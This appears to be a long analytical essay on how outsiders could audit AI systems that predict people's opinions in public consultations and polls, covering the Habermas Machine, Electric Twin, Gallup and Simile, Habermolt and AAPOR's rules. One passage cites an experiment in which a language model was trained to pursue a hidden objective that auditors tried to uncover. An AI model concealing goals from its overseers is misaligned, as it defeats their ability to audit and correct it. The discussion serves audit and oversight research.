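All these results concern statements selected by the simulated election. The article gives no held-out accuracy for the reward model, such as how often it correctly predicts which of two statements a new participant will prefer. In its supplementary materials, *Habermas Machine* reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model that Google had not trained for this task, predicted people's rankings better than chance but significantly worse than the reward model did. This is some evidence for specialised training, but the reward model could still be wrong often.

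In small groups, errors about individual preferences easily change the predicted majority. If three people prefer A, two prefer B, and the model is right about each of them 80% of the time, the predicted majority will favour A only about 65% of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

Average accuracy can also hide consistently poor predictions for one person. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, argue that a fair reward model must be equally accurate for everyone, and they worry that it may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. If the model is right 90% of the time about four members of a group and 50% of the time about the fifth, its average accuracy is 82%, even though the fifth member's simulated vote is no better than random.

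The same paper proposes showing participants their predicted rankings so that they can correct them. This could double as a held-out test if participants ranked the statements before seeing the predictions, which might otherwise influence their answers.

There is indirect evidence that the predictions help. When the researchers removed parts of the system to see which mattered, they found that the simulated election contributed most to people's endorsement of the statements. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, tested an earlier version by leaving out the opinions of one or two members of a five-person group without telling anyone. The people left out rated their agreement with the resulting statement 0.47 points lower, on a seven-point scale, than the people whose opinions the system had used, but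 they rated its quality almost the same.

The statements therefore responded to what particular people had written. An auditor who controls the system's inputs could repeat this perturbation test, which used real human answers. The test doesn't isolate the reward model, because the missing opinions would also have affected the drafts.

Bakker and colleagues also had everyone rate the statements twice and dropped the least consistent raters from the reward model's training data. This is sensible for training, but an auditor should keep inconsistent raters in the test, because such people will take part in the consultation too.

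### What an outsider can re-run

In their statement on data and materials, Tessler and colleagues list the questions and the human feedback used for training and evaluation, all free to download. The supplementary materials cover the prompts. The statement does not list weights for either model or code to run them.

With the human answers, anyone can recompute the 56%, try another adjustment for length, or count the groups that became unanimous. The researchers preregistered their main analyses, so an outsider can also check whether they kept to the plan. Their exploratory findings are most worth reanalysing. For example, in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to match the UK population, they found some evidence that opinion shifted in the same direction across groups on five of nine questions.

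An auditor can also check the claim that the system respects minorities. The researchers used a separate language model to place each opinion and statement on a scale from disagreement to agreement, and then estimated how much weight the minority's opinions had in each statement. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. These results may depend on which model placed the opinions and statements, so an auditor could repeat the analysis with a different model or have people place the statements.

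Other researchers already use the data. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) applies a measure of ambiguity to the system's statements on eight topics, with about 70 statements per topic. Even a simple count of the people who contributed to the training data would be useful, because the 2024 article gives 2,473 and the 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues gives 2,110. The two figures may refer to different subsets, and the released files should show whether they do.

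None of this tests the reward model. To measure its accuracy, an outsider would need its predictions for the people whose rankings are public, or the weights to regenerate them. An outsider could train a new reward model on the released rankings, but that would test the new model instead of the original.

The public rankings also omit the drafts that lost the simulated election, because participants never saw them. The rankings do include some statements that skipped the election as part of an experiment. An auditor could collect the missing rankings in new sessions. Reading all 16 drafts would mean about 2,000 words per participant, so each group might instead rank the simulated winner and three randomly chosen losers, without knowing which was which. If the predictions were no better than chance, the simulated winner would come first about a quarter of the time.

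Documentation can help an auditor decide what to test. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) includes a partial "democratic system card", a structured description of what a system does and leaves out, for the Habermas Machine. According to one entry, the machine doesn't inform participants about the issue and only looks for common ground among people who are already informed. An organiser consulting the public on an unfamiliar question about AI would want to know that before looking at any accuracy figure.

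### When someone else owns the model

Google DeepMind trained both models itself, so it could keep exact copies and let an auditor re-run a consultation years later. A developer who builds on another company's model can't promise that. Tessler and colleagues point out that someone could also build a Habermas Machine by prompting chatbots such as Gemini, ChatGPT or Claude. An outsider could then query the same model as the developer without the developer's permission, but only while the vendor offered it.

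If a developer uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to predict ratings, for example, outsiders can repeat the predictions only as long as OpenAI keeps that version of the model running. They can't use a newer model with a similar name to repeat them.

If the developer recorded every prompt and every predicted rating, an auditor could still compare the old predictions with human answers after the model was no longer available. But the auditor couldn't try new rewordings or attacks. To keep those tests possible, the developer could use a model whose weights anyone may download and keep, though it might be less accurate, or get the vendor to agree to keep the version available until the audit is over.

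### Matching the access to the question

The table sets out the least access that would usually answer each question.

| Audit question | Access needed |
|---|---|
| How accurate are the predictions for new participants? | Queries, plus human answers that the auditor collects |
| Did an update change the predictions? | Queries to fixed versions from before and after it |
| Did the system follow its stated procedure in this consultation? | Prompts and logs, including rejected drafts and predicted rankings |
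| Whose opinions shaped the statement? | A fixed version, prompts, logs and participants' raw submissions |
| Did the training include the test questions or their answers? | Training data |
| Does the model infer people's group identity and rely on it? | Weights, plus the group membership of some participants |

An auditor needs to be able to query individual components of the Habermas Machine. Someone who can only submit opinions and read the finished statement is testing both models and the election at once. If the statement is bad, the drafts may all have been poor, or the reward model may have discarded a good one. Querying the reward model directly would help show which happened.

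An auditor needs more material to trace a statement back to particular opinions. In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Zaghouani (2026) proposes linking each clause to the submissions it resembles, then removing a submission and generating the text again to see whether the clause changes. Removal is a better test than resemblance, because a clause can resemble an opinion that had no effect on it. But if two people made the same point, removing one submission may change nothing, even though the point mattered. As in other perturbation tests, an auditor would also need to run each version several times. Zaghouani offers the method as a blueprint for others to test.

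Logs matter even more in large consultations. For a discussion among 1,000 people, Tessler and colleagues suggest 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would write a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and then one for the whole group. Participants and auditors could inspect the statements at every level, giving an auditor 111 statements to sample from.

An auditor could use those intermediate statements to find where a minority's view was lost. If three in ten people at every table hold a view and each table's statement reflects only the majority, the view is lost before the second stage, although 300 people hold it. The final statement would still look like a faithful summary of the ten statements that went into it.

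### What the weights add

Even if a participant never mentions her ethnicity, the reward model might infer it from her phrasing and score statements accordingly. An auditor who can only query the model can rewrite opinions in another dialect, without altering their meaning, and check whether the scores change. This test detects only dependence on cues that the auditor thought to vary.

An auditor who has the weights can record the numbers the model computes while processing each opinion, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict group membership from them. If the probe works on opinions that weren't used to train it, those numbers contain information about group membership. That information may not affect the scores, so the auditor can alter the part of the computation that carries it and check whether the predicted rankings change.

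Finding such an effect doesn't prove that the model is unfair. Groups may differ in their preferences, and a model that ignored all information about group identity might be less accurate for everyone. Whether the model should use such information is an ethical question, and in some places a legal one. An auditor with access to the weights would still need to ask participants what they think, and couldn't stop an organiser from editing the prompt after the audit.

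*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the general case for deeper access. An auditor who can only query a model tests a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and can easily miss rare faults. Queries also reveal little about what causes a fault. An auditor who has the weights can calculate which changes to a text would most alter the output, which makes attacks much stronger. They could use this method to find the nonsensical strings that Gudiño-Rosero's attacks left out.

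Casper and colleagues also argue for what they call outside-the-box access, meaning access to the code, documentation, training data and results of the developer's own tests. They want auditors to disclose how much access they had, because readers can't interpret an audit that found no problems without knowing how much the auditors could examine.

A later experiment gives them some support. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue an objective that they kept secret from four teams of auditors. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The experiment doesn't show how much the weights and the training data each helped, and four teams is a very small sample.

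An auditor who is comparing a preference-predicting model's predictions with held-out data gains little from access to the weights. The weights are more useful for finding a bias that affects a single topic or appears only when an opinion contains a certain phrase, because queries are likely to miss it. The case for white-box access is therefore strongest when someone has a motive to rig the result. The Habermas Machine's reward model has only 1.4 billion weights and would run on an ordinary gaming computer, so cost is a poor reason to refuse such access.

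### Privacy, trade secrets and security

Participants have good reason to object if an organiser hands an auditor their raw submissions. Opinions on contested issues can reveal a person's politics, and removing names doesn't help much if someone writes about her job at the only pharmacy in the village. Yet an auditor may need to link each opinion to its author's rankings and group membership. The organiser should ask for consent to independent checks at the start, because consent may be impossible to get later. Participants in the interviews collected by Park and colleagues, for example, agreed only to academic use.

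A secure computing environment reduces the exposure. The submissions stay on a controlled computer, the auditor runs the analysis there, and a reviewer releases only totals for groups large enough to conceal individuals. This works well for accuracy figures, though it may rule out results for the smallest groups, which are often the ones the auditor is worried about. It is also poorly suited to quoting a submission to show that a statement misrepresented it, and the auditor would need the participant's permission to do so.

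Developers may worry that an audit will expose their prompts and training methods to competitors. Much of this concern can be addressed by having the auditor work on the developer's premises and sign an agreement that keeps the methods confidential but not the verdict. However, the developer controls the machine and could present a better-behaved model than the one it sells. Running the same inputs through the inspected model and the live service would expose a crude substitution. The auditor can also record a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and use it on a later visit to check that the model is the same.

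The security objection is that someone could steal the weights and misuse the model. This concern is serious for the most capable commercial models but much weaker for a small reward model built on a language model from 2022. A developer who rents a commercial model usually has no weights to share and would need the vendor's cooperation to give an auditor access. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to hosting embedded outside evaluators and OpenAI pledged to do the same, but those pledges concern the safety of frontier models, not the accuracy of predicted opinions.

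An auditor can avoid most of these difficulties by using its own test questions and recruiting separate people for a held-out comparison. Neither the developer nor the consultation's participants then have to reveal anything, including prompts or weights. But the developer can record the questions as they arrive, so the auditor needs new ones each time.

A sensible contract might start with query access and give the auditor the right to ask for logs, submissions or weights if the tests find an error that the auditor can't explain through queries. If someone might want to rig the decision, the auditor should have that right from the start.

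## Electric Twin and Gallup: who counts as an independent auditor

Full access to a model adds little to an auditor's credibility if the auditor profits from a good result. In July 2026, the co-founder of Electric Twin, a company that simulates survey respondents, said a study had tested its product with "independent oversight". The company had paid for the study, and he was one of its two authors.

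### Seven human samples and a simulated one

Ben Warner, Electric Twin's co-founder, is also a visiting senior fellow at the London School of Economics (LSE). His co-author, Michael Muthukrishna, is a professor at the LSE and New York University. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study* that they gave the same questionnaire to Electric Twin's synthetic audience and to 7,755 people in the UK, recruited through seven online services. Two of the services were panels that people volunteer to join, two combined respondents from several sources, two found people through Facebook and Instagram, and the seventh was Prolific, which pays people to take part in online studies. The questions covered financial outlook, grocery shopping, social media and British military intervention in Ukraine.

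The human services' results differed by statistically significant margins on all seven substantive questions, even though every service had the same recruitment targets. Voting intention varied by as much as 20 percentage points. On most questions, the synthetic audience's result fell within the range of the human results.

The authors preregistered the study and disclosed that Electric Twin funded it and that both of them hold shares and have founding or advisory roles in the company. Stack Data Strategy, a polling firm, ran the human fieldwork. The firm lists itself on its *Public polling* page as a member of the British Polling Council, so it had a professional reputation to protect.

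The argument for using the human range as the standard is that clients already face it. A company usually buys a survey from one service and never learns what the other six would have found. Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study* quotes the paper's conclusion that "no single platform emerged as superior on all fronts", and reports that the choice of service could change a client's decision. If a simulated audience stays inside the range, a client who uses it arguably takes no more risk than one who picks a service at random. The paper recommends simulated audiences for exploratory work before a larger human study, and the argument is reasonable for that purpose.

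### Why the human range is a lenient test

Suppose seven services estimate support for a proposal at 38%, 41%, 43%, 44%, 46%, 49% and 58%, and the true figure is 44%. A synthetic audience that estimates 57% passes because it falls within their range, although it is 13 points too high and wrongly shows majority support. Adding a worse service can only widen the range and make the test easier. In the study, the two services that recruited through Facebook and Instagram had nearly twice the rate of failed attention checks and duplicate accounts found in Prolific and the traditional panels. The researchers removed those responses, but the two services' remaining respondents were still older than the rest.

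Even a good service will sometimes fall outside the range of the others. If eight services are equally good and differ only by chance, each has a two-in-eight chance of giving the highest or lowest figure, which would put it outside the range of the other seven. Over seven questions, a real eighth service would be inside the range about five times. Falling inside the range on "most questions" is therefore roughly what a real service would achieve, which counts in Electric Twin's favour. But a synthetic audience could match that record while making large errors on the questions where the services differ most.

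How demanding the standard is depends on which range the authors used. Lagonsin reports that weighting each sample by age, gender, education and past vote reduced the differences between services by more than 80%, which would shrink a 20-point range to less than 4 points, a demanding standard. Neither press account specifies whether the synthetic audience fell within the weighted or the unweighted range, or how far it missed on the remaining questions, which are the first two things an outside auditor would want to know.

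A fairer test would measure how far every result is from the best available benchmark, such as a survey of randomly selected people. In the example above, six of the seven services are closer to the truth than the synthetic audience. In consultations about AI, a benchmark of volunteers can mislead. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* compares the answers of 1,510 Americans from Prolific with those of 1,099 from a nationally representative Ipsos sample, all collected in late 2024. The Prolific group closely matched the census on age and sex, but its views on AI differed substantially from the Ipsos group's. A synthetic audience that agreed with the Prolific group could therefore still misrepresent the public.

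The paper's main claim, as Research Live quotes it, is also limited to "central tendencies", or averages. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) argues that matching averages isn't enough when a client wants to know how people within a group differ, and that simulated respondents should also skip questions and contradict themselves about as often as real ones do. For example, in Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 40% of Americans but only 3% of their digital twins said "keeps his promises" describes Donald Trump "not at all well". On a scale from 1 to 4, the averages were 2.14 for the Americans and 2.55 for the twins. An organiser who saw only those averages would not know that nearly all of the strongest critics were missing from the simulated responses.

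### Gallup as tester and partner

Gallup is testing simulations made by Simile, which three members of Park's team co-founded. In *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, Marlar and Ritter explain that about 1,000 members of Gallup's panel gave in-depth interviews, starting in autumn 2025. Simile's method turns each interview, together with ordinary survey answers, into an agent, or digital twin. Gallup then compares the agents' answers with those of its panel. Because Gallup recruits that panel by random selection, it is a much better benchmark than a panel of volunteers.

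Marlar and Ritter list five things that Gallup plans to measure:

- how much accuracy falls as questions move away from the topics of the interviews
- how much accuracy improves when the agents have more information
- whether the agents reproduce known differences between demographic groups
- whether they do equally well with different question formats and answer scales
- how quickly their predictions go out of date

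These are the right questions for a consultation on AI, especially the first, since few interviews will have covered a chatbot's memory settings. Gallup's early result hints at the answer. For the general population, the simulated answers were close enough to the human ones to justify further work, "particularly" on questions close to the interview topics. The post gives no figures and doesn't identify the questions, so readers can't tell whether "close enough" means an error of 2 points or 12. Gallup promises results in future articles but doesn't appear to have published any yet.

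Marlar and Ritter describe Gallup as "independently validating" Simile's method, but they report in the same post that Gallup and Simile are developing new banks of agents together. Simile's website invites customers to join a "Simile x Gallup waitlist" and advertises an "empirically validated" platform anchored in Gallup's panel. Mediafax's *Un startup din Silicon Valley vrea să înlocuiască sondajele de opinie*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the partnership's purpose as simulating the public's answers to policy questions. Gallup is therefore helping to build the product it is testing, and the market for that product includes public consultations.

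Gallup's evidence still has some value. Gallup has promised never to present simulated answers as human ones or to use them in its published population estimates, and a false endorsement could damage a reputation that took 90 years to build. But because Gallup uses the same panel to build the agents and to test them, the test can miss biases in the panel itself. If people who agree to join the panel are unusually interested in politics, the agents will share that trait, and comparing them with other panel members won't reveal it.

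The Next Web's *To find out what customers think, this $2bn startup asks their AI* (2026) reports that Simile raised $200 million in July at a valuation of $2 billion. Simile's self-reported accuracy is 85% to 99%, depending on the group, but the article doesn't specify the measure. Simile also charges partly by the number of agents. Verasight gained almost nothing from simulating more people, so clients could use an independent check on whether a larger panel is worth paying for, which none of Gallup's five questions covers.

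### Five questions about independence

People can influence an audit at several points, so it helps to ask who pays for it, who chooses the questions, who holds the human answers, who controls publication, and who can end the engagement.

Auditors have to be paid, and a fee alone doesn't necessarily bias an audit. A fixed fee paid in advance is the same whatever the audit finds, although an auditor who hopes for repeat business may still go easy on a client. Shares in the audited company are a worse conflict of interest because their value depends on whether customers trust the product. Some laws, including New York City's rules on hiring algorithms, would disqualify an auditor who held them.

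The choice of questions can determine the score, because a system like Verasight's does very well on some questions and badly on others. Preregistration doesn't prevent researchers from choosing easy questions or a lenient standard at the start. It also matters who holds the human answers, because a developer who sees them before the predictions are final can adjust the model to fit them.

The last two questions concern unpublished results. Suppose a poor model has a 20% chance of passing any one audit by luck. If its developer commissions five audits and publishes only the best, the chance of at least one pass is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). A developer who can cancel an audit when the early results look bad has the same advantage, without suppressing a finished report. Registering every audit publicly before it begins would at least reveal which ones were cancelled or never published.

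| | Electric Twin study | Gallup and Simile |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Electric Twin | Undisclosed |
| Who chooses the questions? | Presumably the two authors | Apparently Gallup |
| Who holds the human answers? | Stack Data Strategy collected them; the press accounts don't cover later access | Gallup |
| Who controls publication? | Presumably the two authors | Gallup promises to publish; whether Simile has a veto is undisclosed |
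| Who can end the engagement? | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

The Electric Twin study is best understood as a developer's own test with good disclosure. Separate fieldwork was a useful safeguard, but two shareholders still chose the standard and interpreted the results. The company could fix much of this by having someone without shares set the questions and the pass mark, and withhold the human answers until the predictions are submitted.

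Gallup has the stronger claim to independence because it controls the human answers. Whether it is free to publish a bad result depends on a contract that outsiders haven't seen, and neither its post nor Simile's website gives the commercial terms. The two companies would lose little by publishing the relevant clauses. Even if they did, Gallup could not be a third-party auditor of agents it had helped to build.

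### Universities, pollsters and rivals

Universities have the expertise, and academics can usually publish what they find. But a university post doesn't rule out a stake in the product, as the Electric Twin study shows. Ipsos is building panels of digital twins with Stanford University, and its announcement quotes Robb Willer, a Stanford sociologist who co-wrote the interview study by Park and colleagues. An organiser should check each researcher's interests rather than rely on the institution's name.

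A company's involvement doesn't guarantee a flattering result, either. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes a study by three university researchers and one from a company lab. They ran a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with human samples from Prolific and 21 synthetic datasets from three language models. The synthetic samples became good at reproducing their own earlier results, but not equally good at reproducing the human ones. This weakens Warner's argument that synthetic audiences deserve a place in research partly because they are repeatable.

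Academics also tend to test methods rather than commercial products, because products cost money and their owners can refuse access. *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (Venkat, 2026) presents a free platform on which anyone can run a survey on digital twins, and demonstrates it on the mega-study's 19 experiments. Researchers who use it don't have to build their own system. But its main set of twins comes from the mega-study's panel, so its results wouldn't carry over to Simile or Electric Twin.

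Unlike most other candidates, pollsters have a supply of fresh human answers. They can also run simulated polls close to the dates of real ones, which Pew tried to do so that news events wouldn't distort the comparison, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026). But the language model was expensive to run, so even Pew simulated only 6,700 of the 8,512 people in one survey.

Pollsters without a stake in the outcome are hard to find. YouGov (2026) markets its own digital twins as "fundamentally different – and better", while Ipsos and Gallup are developing theirs with partners. Pollsters that sell only human surveys could lose business to the models they would be auditing.

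Rival firms have the strongest motive to look for faults, and their verdicts so far have suited their interests. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports that Prolific's researchers surveyed 996 Americans and then simulated them with increasing amounts of information, up to full interview transcripts. They concluded that such simulations suit exploratory research but can't replace measurement. Research Live's *Synthetic data survey responses ‘significantly different’ to humans, finds study* reports another unfavourable verdict, from the research agency Strat7, whose head of AI took the study as evidence of the need for research with real people. Like Verasight, both firms have a commercial reason to welcome that conclusion. It may still be right, as the mega-study's researchers also reported poor results, even though they had built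 the twins they tested.

Rivals that sell simulations have less reason to attack measures that make the whole industry look good. Artificial Societies, a competitor, repeats on its comparison page Electric Twin's claim to score 95.5% on a measure calculated as one minus the mean absolute error. If that measure averages over answer options, as Verasight's did, even poor predictions can score highly. On its worst question, Verasight's system assigned 32% of answers to the wrong options and would still have scored 87%. Rivals are probably most useful for suggesting difficult questions and attacks, while someone else does the scoring.

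### Public bodies and specialist auditors

A public body has no product to sell, and the law could give it the power to demand logs or weights. There is little sign that any public body has used such powers on models that predict preferences. The US National Academies host slides that list reasons to be sceptical of simulated respondents, including their sensitivity to the prompt, but the slides are not an audit. A government department that organises a consultation isn't independent of it, so it would have to hand the audit to an agency it doesn't control.

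Specialist auditors could apply the same tests to many models, which would make the results comparable. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, has begun developing a method. CIP's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* argues that developers should verify digital twins before anyone uses them for democratic innovation. But a specialist that depends on developers' fees may hesitate to fail their models. A fund that several organisers paid into, and that assigned auditors without consulting the developers, would reduce this risk. A specialist that also runs consultations could still end up auditing a tool it uses.

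### What people could correct in Habermolt

The people being predicted know their own views better than any auditor does, and some would like to check the predictions themselves. In a Prolific survey of 3,046 of its participants in 15 countries, 84% considered the ability to review and correct their digital twin essential or very important, according to the company's press release *Majority of Survey Participants View AI Replacements with Skepticism*. Prolific has an interest in that finding because it profits when researchers keep real people involved.

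Habermolt, a public website, has given people this ability. Low, Duys and colleagues built the platform and describe it in *HABERMOLT* (2026). An agent interviews its user and stores what it learns in a text called its memory. It then joins discussions on its own at intervals the user chooses, writes an opinion on the user's behalf and ranks the proposed consensus statements, which are all written by agents. The platform uses the Schulze method to pick a winner from the rankings, as the Habermas Machine does.

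Users can edit their agent's memory, opinions, rankings and written statements, and can withdraw an opinion altogether. Once a week, the platform emails each user the recent agent action that a language model rates as most likely to misrepresent them, so that they can review it. These users have far more control than the participants in the other cases had.

Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the platform, only eight (9%) had ever revised one. The agents could have misrepresented only 9% of users, all of whom noticed and made a correction, but the figure is equally consistent with their misrepresenting 45% of users, one in five of whom made a correction. The absence of a complaint is therefore weak evidence that a prediction was right.

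Some signs suggest that the agents did not capture what was distinctive about their users. Opinions within a discussion were more similar when the agents wrote them without a fresh interview on the topic (average similarity 0.745) than when they interviewed the user first (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Low and colleagues caution that the diversity of opinions is an imperfect measure of faithful representation, and the interview group had only 33 opinions.

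The corrections had limits too. Changing an agent's memory affects only what it does next, so if the agent has already joined 30 discussions with the same mistaken belief, the user has to find and correct 30 opinions. The platform also has no way to distinguish a user who edits an opinion to correct the agent's mistake from one who has changed her mind, although only the first case is a prediction error. And when someone adds a statement, the platform places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents next review it, so the result temporarily includes preferences that neither the users nor their agents have expressed.

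The weekly email can also miss errors. The language model checks each action against the agent's memory, so an opinion that matches a wrong memory will look safe. An auditor couldn't estimate the overall error rate from users' replies to these emails either, because the platform selects the actions most likely to be wrong.

An outside auditor could get better evidence from the same people by choosing users and discussions at random and paying the users for their time. Each user would first write a short opinion and rank the statements herself, as in any held-out comparison, then mark anything in the agent's versions that misrepresents her. Her corrections would help explain the agent's errors.

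## Rules an audit could rest on: the pollsters' code and New York's hiring-algorithm law

An outsider can't audit predictions that an organiser has presented as votes. In June 2026, the main professional association of American pollsters adopted rules that require researchers to label such predictions. New York City has gone further in a different field, requiring employers since 2023 to get independent audits of some hiring algorithms. Neither set of rules was written with consultations in mind, but both are useful precedents.

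### When a prediction counts as a poll

In March 2026, Axios reported on a survey in which 88% of Americans called maternal mortality a serious problem. No Americans had answered it. A company called Aaru had simulated them, as a note at the bottom of the release explained. FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) cites this case in announcing that the site, which averages polls, will exclude any that contain simulated respondents. Its reasoning is that a poll measures opinion by asking people, whereas a simulation predicts what they would say. Simulations may also share sources and therefore errors, so averaging them wouldn't cancel the errors out. (The site's founder is the same Morris who ran Verasight's experiments.)

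*The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) defines participants and respondents as human beings. Under the code, responses that AI generates, infers or models do not count as coming from participants, and researchers who include them in a study of public opinion must identify them. Nor should anyone use "poll", "survey" or similar terms for data created through AI. According to AAPOR's *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026), 96% of the members who voted approved the revised code.

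The rule is less clear for studies that mix human and AI-generated data. AAPOR (2026) said in its April summary of the changes that the terms could not be used for AI-generated data "alone". The adopted code omits that word but says that a poll's "primary source" of data is human. A study with 600 interviews and 400 simulated responses could therefore presumably still be called a poll if the researchers reported the 600 and made clear that not every participant was human, though FiftyPlusOne would exclude it.

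Consultations on Remesh or Polis are a harder case, because the participants are all real people but a model may have predicted most of their votes. The code's definition of public opinion research is broad enough to cover these consultations, as it includes any systematic collection and analysis of information about people's attitudes. An organiser who followed the code would have to disclose the use of a model to fill in missing votes. But the code has no specific rule for predicted votes from real people, and an organiser could truthfully report 1,000 human participants when only 50 of them had voted on a given proposal.

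### What disclosure lets an outsider check

Researchers must disclose most of the relevant facts when they release their results.

| Disclosure | What an outsider can check | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the AI performed and how it generated any responses | Whether predictions replaced human answers | Whether the predictions were right |
| Number of human responses | How much of the result comes from people | Whether those people resemble everyone else |
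| Human oversight or validation of the AI | Whether anyone claims to have tested it | Whether the test suited this consultation |
| Sponsor and researchers | Who paid for the work and who did it | Whether the researchers own shares in the developer |
| Limitations, including those of the AI | Which weaknesses the researchers admit | Weaknesses they don't know about or leave out |

The validation requirement is easy to satisfy because researchers can link to an existing validation or the AI provider's documentation, or say they don't know whether anyone validated the output. A developer's brochure could meet the requirement even if it reports a test about an election and the consultation is about chatbots.

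Outsiders can also request the unweighted number of responses behind subgroup results and enough detail to replicate the statistical models, which researchers must provide within 30 days. The code expects researchers to share a dataset with identifying details removed, although they may withhold it for up to a year. If those who commission the research can never release the dataset, they must explain why.

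In the chatbot example, if someone asks how many responses the 64% support in group B is based on, the organiser should answer ten, but one who counted predicted votes might answer 200. The dataset would show the correct number if it marked which votes were real, but it might arrive a year later, when the rule on chatbot memory was already in force.

### What the task force recommends

The code leaves advice on good methods to other publications, such as *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a report by Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) for a task force that AAPOR commissioned. They consider simulated responses the riskiest of the main uses of AI in surveys, especially when a model fills in answers for groups that are sparse or absent in the human data, as group B is.

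The task force would have researchers evaluate a model on four criteria:

- validity: whether the model performs the intended task, such as predicting realistic human answers rather than stereotypes
- performance: how well it does so, on a measure and with a pass mark chosen in advance
- sensitivity: whether reasonable changes to the prompt, data or model alter the conclusions
- reliability: whether the same procedure gives consistent results when repeated

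Held-out comparisons measure performance, perturbation tests measure sensitivity, and rerunning a fixed set of inputs after an update checks reliability. Resistance to manipulation, which red-teaming tests, appears only in a supplementary list of criteria that may matter for some tasks.

For predictions, the task force considers it crucial to validate the model against separate data, collected for the task at hand from people in the target population. Ideally, some real people should answer the same questions as the simulated ones, either before researchers generate the full set of predictions or, if necessary, afterwards. The task force also advises researchers to keep monitoring the model while it is in use and not to rely solely on other language models to judge its output.

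This is sound advice and closely matches what the evidence from digital twins and synthetic polls would suggest, but it is only advice. The task force doesn't set a maximum error or prescribe a method of validation, because it thinks the right check depends on the task and will change with the technology. The disclosures it requires are close to those in the code. The model's version, settings, prompts and similar details are on a second list of "enhanced" disclosures, which the task force urges academic journals to demand. Researchers who use a commercial product may not know these details, and the task force doesn't require vendors to reveal them.

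One of the task force's own example statements shows how little the minimum requires. It describes 500 synthetic responses, states that they have no margin of error, and warns that the method may introduce bias. It also states that researchers "reviewed model specifications and output distributions" and links to earlier validation work. The statement is honest and would prevent a repeat of the maternal-health story, but it doesn't compare the synthetic responses with any human answers.

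The task force includes academics and employees of Microsoft, Meta, Pew and Gallup. One of its two chairs, Jenny Marlar of Gallup, co-wrote the post about Gallup's work with Simile and was in charge of AAPOR's standards in 2025–26. Her expertise clearly qualifies her, but her employer is developing the kind of product that the rules cover.

### How AAPOR enforces the code

Anyone can submit a written complaint about a possible violation, and it can name people or firms that don't belong to AAPOR. Under AAPOR's *Schedule of Procedures for Code Violations*, last revised in May 2009, the head of standards and one colleague decide whether the complaint warrants action. If AAPOR's council votes to investigate, a committee of three to five members examines the evidence. Nobody with a conflict of interest may serve on the committee, and only the council knows who its members are. The council then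 decides the case, and the accused can ask for a hearing.

AAPOR's strongest sanctions are public censure and, for members, expulsion. It can't fine anyone or make a company hand over a model. If someone accused of inadequate disclosure provides the missing information at the start, the council may drop the matter.

In 2009, AAPOR publicly found the polling firm Strategic Vision in violation of its code. AAPOR had spent more than a year asking for details of the firm's polls, including sponsors and response rates, and the firm supplied only some of them after a formal complaint, according to Research Live's *AAPOR calls out Strategic Vision over poll disclosure*. Stephen Blumberg, who then headed AAPOR's standards committee, stressed that the investigation had not addressed the polls' accuracy, so a firm that disclosed everything about an inaccurate poll would presumably have been cleared.

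Outsiders can't tell how often such cases arise. Blumberg told HuffPost (2009) that AAPOR could not reveal whether it had received other complaints or taken any action short of public censure. Even the person who complained doesn't learn of a private censure. So an organiser choosing a developer can't treat a clean public record as evidence of good conduct.

AAPOR also runs a voluntary Transparency Initiative for organisations that commit to disclosing their methods routinely. It has 84 members, and AAPOR completed 37 reviews of them in the past year. These reviews don't require a complaint, which is an advantage, but they too concern disclosure. The code forbids members to cite their adherence to it as proof of competence.

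### Why an accurate prediction is not participation

Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* that predicted votes would lack much of what makes democracy valuable, even if an organiser disclosed everything and an auditor found every prediction correct. They doubt that language models can represent people reliably, but set that doubt aside to ask what would be lost if the models worked.

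When a language model writes the winning statement or predicts the votes, the losing side loses a reason to accept the result. People who lose a majority vote can see how they lost, but nobody can inspect a model's reasoning in the same way or rule out interference. An audit can partly address this, because an auditor can compare predictions with real votes and check that the organiser followed its own rules. But the losers would then have to trust the auditor, whereas they can follow a show of hands themselves.

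Lazar and Manuali also value taking part in politics for its own sake. When a model votes for people, they neither take part nor meet those who disagree with them. Someone who opposes chatbots with long memories might change her mind after talking to a man whose mother has dementia and relies on one. A developer could reply that a good model of considered interests would predict that change, but for Lazar and Manuali, part of the value lies in going through the exchange and coming to see the other person's side, which a more accurate model could not supply.

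They also have a practical worry. Public argument brings out information that would otherwise stay hidden and sometimes produces proposals nobody had beforehand. A model that extrapolates from people's earlier answers may do neither.

People's later approval doesn't fully answer these objections. In one test of generative social choice, the method that Fish and colleagues proposed for choosing a slate, 84% of participants said their assigned statement from the slate captured their view on abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally". Lazar and Manuali point out that the other 16% saw a significant gap between the statement and their view, that people might be more demanding if the decision affected them, and that they might have liked a different slate better.

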